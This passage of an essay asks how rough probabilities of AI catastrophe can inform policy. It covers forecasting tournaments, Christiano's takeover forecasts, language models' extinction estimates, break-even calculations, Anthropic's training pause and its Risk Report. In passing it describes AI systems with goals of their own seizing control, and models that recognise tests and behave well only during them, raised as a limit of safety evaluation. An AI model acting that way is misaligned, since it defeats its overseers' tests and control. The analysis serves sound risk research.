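A forecaster could pass the test by learning from long experience how seldom governments fall or dams burst, and still have no idea how a superintelligent machine would behave. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about an election forecaster who suddenly predicts an alien landing, and it is the stronger part of their argument. Scoring can identify people who exaggerate small risks in general, but not people who exaggerate only the risk from AI.

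### What rounding does to a forecast

Critics often say that numerical forecasts are more precise than the knowledge behind them. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this for questions about world politics in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015, on 380 questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a broader category and measured how much the Brier score got worse. Rounding would have done no harm if the extra digits had been noise.

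| Categories after rounding | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two, as when analysts write "we judge that" | 31% | 562% |
| Three, like low, medium and high confidence | 12% | 236% |
| Seven of equal width | 2% | 40% |
| Seven in the US intelligence agencies' 2015 guidelines | 0.7% | 6% |

The percentages for superforecasters are so large partly because their original errors were very small and because a few questions raise the average. Their median increase in error with seven equal categories was 10%. Even so, the average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven categories, more than the seven in the official guidelines.

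Vague words have also misled decision-makers. Friedman and colleagues recall that before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the US military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". He took this to mean the odds were good.

The study is less helpful about very small probabilities. The lowest of the seven equal categories runs from 0 to 14%, so rounding turns every forecast within it into about 7%. For superforecasters, rounding raised the error in the extreme categories by 86% on average, which suggests that they could tell a 1% event from a 7% one. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, describing an earlier version of the work, reports Friedman as saying that precision helped especially with very rare events. The published results for the whole pool of forecasters are mixed. Rounding their most extreme forecasts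 made the average Brier score slightly worse but the median slightly better, and it improved both the average and the median logarithmic scores. Many of them had apparently been too sure that unlikely things would not happen, the opposite of the error that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect.

The study doesn't test whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, which is the difference at issue for AI. Its forecasts also covered only 76 days on average, while those in the tournament were about the year 2100. The study is good evidence against the claim that numerical forecasts about politics are falsely precise in general, but it doesn't show how accurate the forecasts of an AI catastrophe are.

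### How the tournament's forecasters have done so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts were in their own fields. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which these formulas predict well.

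Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The table shows the probability they gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
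| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each of the four questions, the result favours the experts by between two and four to one. The questions are not independent, because all four came out as they did for much the same reason, which is that AI improved quickly. The combined ratio is therefore probably closer to that for a single question than to the product of all four, which is about 65 to one.

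This does not show that the experts were also right about extinction. They also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were further off. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. People who work on a technology may simply expect it to progress quickly. Besides, a person can foresee how fast AI will improve without knowing whether the result will be dangerous.

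The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks. With so few questions, it could have missed a modest link. The record so far gives no good reason to discard either group's forecasts, so a government that relied on the tournament would have to consider figures from nearly zero to at least 12%.

Later predictions about AI have missed in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025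 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. These results are respectable and support using forecasts of AI's abilities a year or two ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think forecasting such milestones is worthwhile.

### Forecasts in late 2026

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations for AI had hardly changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought that this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They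 also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Most of the change came from one source, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion. They were right to respond to important new evidence, but a forecast that moves by more than a year because of one uncertain estimate may move again when somebody revises that estimate.

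These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, but Paul Christiano has forecast catastrophe itself. He helped invent a standard method of training AI from human feedback, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a series of lectures in Toronto that November by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems with goals of their own would control events on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Geoffrey Hinton, who organises the lectures, gave a similar warning, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026).

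In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Headlines such as *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) made this sound more exact than it was. He was choosing between two powers of ten, as Hellman did for nuclear war, so his answer means a risk above about 3%, the midpoint between 1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale.

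His figures also depend on what companies do. He told Patel that the risk over the next year would be well above 10% if they pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down much, and that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. The three-year figure in EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) applies only if the companies take no proactive steps. Because the 10% figure allows for precautions and the one-in-three figure does not, dividing the first by the second does not show that superintelligence would bring a 30% chance of takeover.

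A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that AI risk, unlike asteroid risk, has no obvious baseline that leaves out efforts to prevent harm. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on what people do, so the risk without any defence is well defined. But companies that build AI also try to make it controllable, because customers want that. Two people who give probabilities of 1% and 10% may therefore agree about the technology and disagree about how careful companies will be. Forecasts that state their conditions, as Christiano's do, avoid some of this confusion.

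A one-year forecast can be tested early, but the most likely result, no takeover, would be very weak evidence of its accuracy. That result has a 90% chance if the risk is 10% and a 99% chance if the risk is 1%, so someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible should then favour the lower one by only 52 to 48. Whether superintelligence arrives would be more informative. If it does not arrive within the year, that favours a forecast of 5% over Christiano's one in three by about 1.4 to one, again assuming that nobody slows down.

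*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects responses to METR's report. Many of the people quoted still doubt these warnings, while others now expect superintelligence much sooner. By contrast, titotal questions the numbers rather than the speed of progress, arguing that estimates of extinction risk are so uncertain that they are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

### Agreement between forecasters and between models

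Mowshowitz presents the new forecasts by Christiano and the AI Futures Project as reactions to the same METR report, so if the report is mistaken, the forecasts may all be mistaken too. When several well-informed people raise their estimates within a few weeks because they found the same report persuasive, their agreement is some evidence that the estimates are right, but weaker evidence than if each had relied on a different source.

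Combining forecasts improves accuracy when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median forecast on the questions with known answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. Shared mistakes do not cancel, and they are hard to notice because they leave the forecasts close together. titotal describes how they can arise. A prominent thinker offers 5% for some new danger, others defer to that figure or anchor on it, and 5% soon becomes the moderate position. If the first person had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead.

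A tournament can even reward agreement. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts, so they paid participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. In a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor object that it works only if effort brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Now that the 2022 medians are public, participants in a future tournament could start from them and make small adjustments, which would narrow the spread of forecasts even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

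Language models' forecasts can agree closely without being independent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers in November 2026 for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. An earlier survey had put the question to 1,321 AI researchers in the same words.

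| Who answered | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 10% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

The models' answers agree with each other far more closely than the researchers' do, but there is little reason to think they are more accurate. All the models learned from human writing, which includes published surveys on this question, and their developers then trained them further in similar ways. Surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

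A standard formula shows that averaging many forecasts can add little when their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging *n* of them is as good as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. For 241 models, that is about two if the correlation is 0.5, and fewer than ten if it is 0.1. Nobody knows the real correlation, because measuring it would require many questions of the same kind whose answers are known.

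Some differences between models are harder to explain as copying from published polls. The typical estimate rises from 7% among the cheapest models to about 13% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. The higher estimates might come from a better analysis of the risk, or only from retaining more of what people have written about it. Estimates from models released since March 2026 are also closer together than those from older models, but no higher. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates would stay the same if developers left published ones out of the training data. If models trained that way still gave 10%, the figure would at least not have been copied from a survey.

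## AI catastrophe: which decisions a rough probability can settle

A government that can't tell whose forecasts to trust can still work out which of its choices depend on whose forecasts are right. For example, two measures might each remove a fifth of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, one at a cost of 0.01% of the value of everything at stake and the other at a cost of 0.5%. Dividing each cost by a fifth gives break-even probabilities of 0.05% and 2.5%. The table applies these thresholds to forecasts from the 2022 tournament.

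| Chance of catastrophe | Whose figure | Net gain from the cheap measure | Net gain from the expensive measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | A sceptic | −0.008% | −0.498% |
| 0.25% | Experts, lower quartile | 0.04% | −0.45% |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, median | 0.066% | −0.424% |
| 1% | Superforecasters, upper quartile | 0.19% | −0.3% |
| 3% | Experts, median | 0.59% | 0.1% |
| 12% | Experts, upper quartile | 2.39% | 1.9% |

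The gains are shares of what is at stake. The cheap measure is worth buying at any probability in the experts' middle range and at the superforecasters' median, so the eightfold gap between the two groups' medians doesn't change the decision. It isn't worth buying for someone who puts the probability at 0.01%, or for the superforecasters whose answers were close to zero.

The expensive measure is worth buying at the experts' median probability but not at the superforecasters', and the experts also disagree among themselves. Averaging doesn't settle the choice, because the quartiles imply only that the mean is at least 3.8% for the experts and at least 0.3% for the superforecasters. Someone who trusts both groups equally therefore gets an average of at least 2.1%, which could easily be above 2.5%. So the objection that nobody can determine the probability succeeds for this purchase.

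The cheap measure is cheap only relative to the stakes. If each of 340 million American lives is worth $10 million, the stakes for the United States alone are $3,400 trillion. The cheap measure then costs $340 billion, about 1% of a year's national output, and the expensive one costs $17 trillion, more than half a year's output. Both results depend on the measures working as described. If the cheap one removed a fiftieth of the risk instead of a fifth, its break-even probability would rise to 0.5%, and the two medians would fall on opposite sides of it, as they already do for the expensive one.

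### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones tries to calculate the right amount of spending directly. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He doesn't think 4% was necessarily the right amount. But if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person.

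In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction that arrives at the end of a period. He counts only the people now alive. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, the period is ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of the risk. Spending equal to one year's output would remove half of that removable part, a second year's worth would remove half of what was left, and so on. If people spend a share *s* of output every year for ten years, the remaining risk is

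0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(10*s*).

*s* is best when the last dollar spent on safety is worth as much as the last dollar consumed. Jones gets 15.8% of output a year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of output each year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
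| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

He also ran 10 million simulations that drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% of output in about two thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very low or the spending achieved little. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the best amount is zero at a risk of 0.1%.

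Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't name the exact figure, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He was claiming that the estimate is accurate enough without being precise, and a range from 5.9% to 29.5% would support that claim if the model were right.

However, the baseline result is inconsistent with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of output every year for ten years costs each American about $134,000. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones suggests in his introduction that spending 5–10% of income a year might be appropriate to remove a 1% risk, but the baseline result is to spend more than that to remove a third of that risk.

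The likely cause is that the equation compares the benefit of ten years' spending with the harm from one year's lost consumption. Counting all ten years on both sides raises the break-even risk in the baseline case from about 0.24% to about 2.4%. The best level of spending then falls to zero in every row of the table except the last, where it is about 5%. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is also too high. Varying the inputs would not have revealed this error in the model.

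Jones may still be right that governments spend far too little. His model assumes that the first 0.1% of a year's output, about $31 billion, would remove only 0.07% of the removable risk. That money might do much better, because people can choose the most promising projects first. If it removed 1% of the removable risk, it would save lives worth about $170 billion at the baseline risk of 1%. The case for spending more than today therefore depends on what the next few billion dollars would achieve. Jones had no data on that, and he chose the effectiveness of spending, like the risk, from a wide range of possibilities.

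### What a six-week delay achieves

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The effect of this delay is hard to estimate, even for people who are sure that the risk of catastrophe is high. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

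The AI Futures Project put the announcement into its forecasting model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects a larger effect from a second commitment, to wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research. If Anthropic kept to this throughout the period when AI is taking over that research, full automation of the research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later.

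These figures measure time, but a government or company needs to know the effect on risk. Suppose each month of postponement removes 1% of the risk, because people use the time to prepare. Six weeks would then remove about 1.4% and two and a half days about 0.08%, a 17-fold difference. If the delay sacrificed 0.001% of what is at stake, its break-even probability would be 0.07% in the first case and 1.2% in the second. A superforecaster who believed the median of 0.38% would support the delay in the first case and oppose it in the second. The experts' and superforecasters' medians differ by a factor of only eight, so in this example the delay's effect on risk is less certain than the probability of catastrophe.

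Both figures could also leave out the main benefit. The delay was meant to make one model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks of security work might matter more than any change in when dangerous capabilities arrive. But a less careful competitor might use the time to take the lead, and the delay would then increase the risk.

As with nuclear arsenals, knowing how high the risk is would not settle what to do about AI, because people who agree that the risk is serious disagree even about whether a complete pause would reduce it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the right choices can make the risk very small, and rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. But he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland recommends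 pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

### A bound that holds for one model

A company deciding whether to keep using a model may need only an upper bound on the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case mostly in words rather than numbers. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the report calls hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment in Anthropic's models "very unlikely".

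It supports this claim with four narrower ones, in which it calls such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They concern earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training of the current models, and tests of those models. Four moderate pieces of evidence can together justify a strong conclusion if they would fail for different reasons, as the separate safety arguments for particle colliders would. But if models recognise tests and behave well during them, the results for both current and earlier models could be misleading. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation.

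In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

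A catastrophe of this kind requires a model that is both misaligned and able to do great harm. The chance of catastrophe is the chance that the model is misaligned multiplied by the chance that a misaligned model would cause one. Suppose the evidence shows only that the first is below 20%, and that the second is at most 1 in 10,000 because the model has limited ability. The chance of catastrophe is then at most 1 in 50,000. A company willing to accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 could use the model without knowing much about its goals.

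For a later model that would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if misaligned, the same evidence would allow a total risk of up to 2%. To stay below 1 in 10,000, the company would have to show a chance of misalignment under 0.1%, so its evidence would need to be 200 times stronger. The bound fails because the new model is more capable, even if the original argument has no known flaws.

The change may come soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR also agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company that relies on its models' limited abilities needs to notice when those limits disappear, and models that speed up AI research could make them disappear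 sooner.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to safety arguments in general. Every such argument relies on simplifications, and they ask whether these are "true enough for the decision in hand". They tried their method on a fictional robot maker that wants an AI to write its code, and on the argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They found that decisions with more at stake need far more rigorous evidence. Timing can matter too, since the claim "The model is too weak to do much harm" might be true enough for a decision in July but badly wrong for one the following spring.

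### Turning a risk into a legal limit

Another way to use a rough estimate is to set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe and forbid any model that exceeds it. Such a limit settles very little until somebody specifies how to treat an uncertain estimate. Suppose the limit is 0.1% a year and a model's risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%. The model fails if the company has to show that the whole range is below the limit, but passes if the government has to show that the whole range is above it. Comparing the mean with the limit would also block the model if each factor of ten in the range were equally likely, because the mean would then be about 0.21%.

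The burden-of-proof rule can therefore matter more than the limit. For this model, the company would fail under the first rule even if the limit were nine times as high, and pass under the second even if it were one-ninth as high.

Current proposals mostly avoid applying a probability directly. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei says the government should be able to block models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public", without giving a figure. Lifland agrees that the government needs this power, but expects contested judgments because the science of risk assessment is immature. Anthropic uses thresholds for what a model can do, such as automating AI research or helping to develop new biological and chemical weapons. Experts could use a numerical limit on risk to help set these thresholds by judging which abilities would push the risk above the limit. Companies would then test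 their models for those abilities.

Testing for an ability is usually easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe, though METR's doubts about the early warning threshold show that the test results can be uncertain too. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials could measure computing power more easily, but it is less closely connected with risk. In both cases, people make the uncertain judgment when they design the rule rather than when they enforce it, so they can at least debate it before a particular company's product is at issue.

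A fixed limit also does not account for how much risk blocking a model would remove. If a foreign competitor would soon release a similar model, blocking one that exceeds the limit might remove very little. The government would still have to estimate the effect of its decision to know whether the limit helped.

### What a government has to justify

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that the forecasts may be inaccurate. They also argue that a government must be able to explain to the public why it restricts people's freedom, and should not base restrictions on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on openly released AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The ban would mostly hurt the people and companies that benefit from these models, and they would be entitled to a better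 reason than a forecaster's guess.

This argument is about legitimacy, and it would hold even if the forecasts were accurate. A company could sensibly follow a forecaster who is always right but can never explain why, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help private decision makers. But a government that closed businesses on that forecaster's word would still owe their owners an explanation it could not give.

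A break-even argument can meet part of this demand. An official can defend the cheap measure by explaining why the risk is probably above 0.05%, without persuading anyone that it is 3%. People who put the risk at 0.4% and people who put it at 10% can both accept that explanation. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% can still reject the explanation, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a reasonable person might hold that view. Their principle therefore rules out the measure unless the government can show why 0.01% is too low.

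The principle also assumes that only restrictions need to be justified. When a government lets a company build something that might kill other people, those people bear a risk they did not choose, and the government is relying on an equally controversial belief that the risk is small. A defender could reply that governments are more responsible for what they do than for what they fail to prevent. But laws already forbid drunk driving and require the testing of new drugs before anyone has been hurt. These laws rest on a great deal of evidence, so they support restricting dangerous activities in general more than any particular restriction on AI.

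Narayanan and Kapoor add that officials misread very small and very large numbers. Their example is Lina Khan, who considered herself an optimist when she headed the US Federal Trade Commission because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only at about a thousandth of that figure. This is a good reason not to give officials a probability alone, but adding a break-even probability would help, because officials could then see which estimates would change the decision.

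### Do restrictions make catastrophe more likely?

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, and they leave the argument for a later essay. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander, who studies methods for estimating AI risk, asks how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise the probability of an AI catastrophe if nobody can estimate that probability reliably.

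Englander is right that saying restrictions increase the risk means saying catastrophe is more likely with them than without them, which is a comparison of probabilities. The claim doesn't strictly contradict the rest of the essay, because someone can know the direction of a change without knowing the level, as the mechanic does with worn brakes. But the mechanic has seen many cars, while Narayanan and Kapoor complain that nobody has relevant past cases or a tested theory for AI catastrophe. Their complaint applies just as much to forecasts of what restrictions would do, so they need a specific argument for the direction, like the one Amodei sketches when he warns that a pause would let authoritarian states build AI first.

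If neither direction is well supported, the uncertainty doesn't favour leaving AI unrestricted or, as Englander acknowledges, restricting it. Restrictions cost money and delay useful products, so someone who thought them equally likely to raise and lower the risk by the same amount would reject them because of the expense and delay. That is a respectable case against restricting AI, but a weaker one than the claim that restrictions would make a catastrophe more likely.

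### Pascal's wager

The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God is very unlikely to exist, because belief could bring infinite happiness. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in some arguments about AI. If extinction is almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives, then even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else, and no evidence about the size of the risk could change the conclusion.

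The warning is justified where the loss has no limit, as the climate case showed, but it does not apply to every calculation that multiplies a small probability by a large loss. If only American lives are counted, a $1 billion project that removes 1% of the risk breaks even at a probability of about 0.003%. The project is worth funding if the risk is 0.01% but not if it is 0.0001%, so evidence about the probability can change the decision, unlike in Pascal's argument. If counting future generations made the loss ten million times larger, as Kent estimated for colliders, the project would break even at about 3 in 10^12, and hardly anyone could be confident that the risk was lower than that.

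Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about finite estimates. Even counting only people now alive, a 1% risk of killing all eight billion means 80 million expected deaths. They fear that such a figure would lead governments to multiply their spending on AI risk or stop AI development, even though no reliable method produced it. At 0.01%, the figure is 800,000 expected deaths, which would still justify a good deal of spending if the spending reduced the risk. But the figure alone doesn't justify stopping AI development, because it doesn't include the lives AI might save or show whether a ban would prevent the deaths.

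### Policies that need no forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates of AI risk and that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. A policy that passes the second test has a break-even probability of zero. If a policy costs *c*, brings other benefits worth *g*, and removes a fraction *r* of the risk of a loss *L*, it breaks even at

(*c* − *g*)/(*rL*).

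When *g* is at least as large as *c*, nobody has to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Better computer security at AI companies might qualify, because it also protects customers' data and trade secrets from ordinary thieves. A government should adopt such policies first. They are also the easiest to justify to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

The test is too strict to apply to every policy. People buy smoke alarms even though an alarm would be useless in a house that couldn't catch fire. The cheap measure also fails the test, although it is worth buying at any risk above 0.05%. Side benefits smaller than a policy's cost can still make it much easier to defend. If the cheap measure cost 0.01% of the stakes and brought other benefits worth 0.008%, its break-even probability would fall from 0.05% to 0.01%, the figure at which Narayanan and Kapoor's sceptic is indifferent.

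Englander's comment suggests adding the opposite test, that a policy should also help on balance if the risk is high. Encouraging the open release of AI models might fail it. If the risk is negligible, open models give researchers and small companies cheap access to a useful technology. If the risk is high, they might give dangerous abilities to people nobody can supervise, and developers can't recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

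## Effects on the far future: when even the better option is unclear

Someone who wants to do the most good over all of time, and not only to prevent a nuclear war or a reactor meltdown, has to count every consequence of an act, including its effects on people who may live thousands of years from now. The evidence about those effects may be so weak that some probabilities consistent with it favour one act and others favour the alternative. The right choice then depends partly on the rule for choosing with a set of probabilities.

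### Four rules

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares the main decision rules using an example in which a person has to choose one of six bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%.

| Bet | Gain if heads | Gain if tails | Range of expected gain | Rules that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
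| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Interval dominance, maximality, gamma-maximin |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Interval dominance rejects an option if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. It rejects bet 4 because bet 4's highest expected value is 2.30 and bet 5's lowest is 2.35.

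Maximality rejects an option if some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the set. This rule also rejects bet 6, because bet 1 has a higher expected value even at a 70% chance of heads, the probability in the set most favorable to bet 6.

E-admissibility keeps only the options that are best at some probability in the set. Bet 2 is best if the chance of heads is below 40%, bet 3 if it is between 40% and two thirds, and bet 1 if it is above two thirds. Bet 5 is never best, although no single bet beats it at every probability in the set. When there are only two options, E-admissibility agrees with maximality.

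Gamma-maximin picks the option with the highest minimum expected value, which is bet 5. It usually selects a single option even if the person knows nothing about the coin, whereas the other three rules narrow the choice further only as the evidence improves.

But gamma-maximin can give opposite answers to the same question. The $1 billion precaution from the first section removes 10% of the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Suppose the probability of that catastrophe is between 0.01% and 1%. The highest expected loss is $100 billion without the precaution and $91 billion with it, including its price, so the rule favours buying. If the rule is applied to the net gain from buying instead, the worst case is an expected loss of $0.9 billion, compared with zero for doing nothing, so the rule favours doing nothing. Maximality doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the difference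 between the options at each probability.

### Ranges that overlap

People sometimes conclude that two options can't be compared because their ranges of expected value overlap. Suppose a loss of 1,000,000 has a probability between 0.1% and 10%, and paying 100 halves that probability.

| Probability without paying | Expected loss without paying | Expected loss with paying | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
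| 0.1% | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 5,100 | 4,900 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 50,100 | 49,900 |

The expected loss is between 1,000 and 100,000 without paying and between 600 and 50,100 with paying. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance doesn't settle the choice. The other three rules all favour paying, because it is better at every probability in the set. Paying looks worse only if its expected loss at a probability of 10% is compared with that of not paying at 0.1%, and the probability cannot be both.

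The comparison does not show which option is better if the probabilities in the set rank the options differently. Suppose that the payment might halve the probability of the loss or might raise it by half, as people fear some arms cuts would. If the probability starts at 1%, paying either saves 4,900 or costs 5,100, and a more exact estimate of the 1% would not show which.

### Bed nets or wishes

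Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that the comparison fails even for a choice that looks easy. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to seriously ill children for about $7,500 each. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the foundation saved a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen thinks a donor who cares only about doing the most good, counting everyone's welfare equally, need not prefer either charity.

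Mogensen's argument starts from the claim that all the consequences of an act count. Because the future may be very long, most of the difference in value between two acts probably lies in consequences too distant for anyone to foresee. He retells the story of Johann Kühberger, who is said to have rescued Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys.

The options in that story can still be compared. *The Cluelessness Objection* explains the philosopher Hilary Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness. In simple cases, an act might have huge effects by chance, but nobody has more reason to expect good effects than bad. Nobody on the riverbank had reason to think that the drowning boy was more likely to cause a genocide than to prevent one. Those possibilities cancelled out in expectation, so the rescue was the better choice.

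In complex cases, there are systematic reasons for each option and no clear way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria might make the future population larger, or smaller if families respond by having fewer children. People also disagree about whether a larger population would be good. Foreign funding for bed nets may also affect local politics and public health services in ways that are hard to measure.

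Suppose that saving one child also has a long-run effect as large as saving or losing 1,000 lives, and that the effect is good with probability *q*. The expected value of saving the child, measured in lives, is

1 + 1,000(2*q* − 1).

The expected value is positive if *q* is above 49.95%. If the evidence allows any *q* from 40% to 60%, the expected value could be anywhere from −199 to +201. A charity that saved two children for the same money, with the same long-run effect, would have almost the same range, −198 to +202. In a simple case, *q* would be exactly 50% and saving the child would be worth 1.

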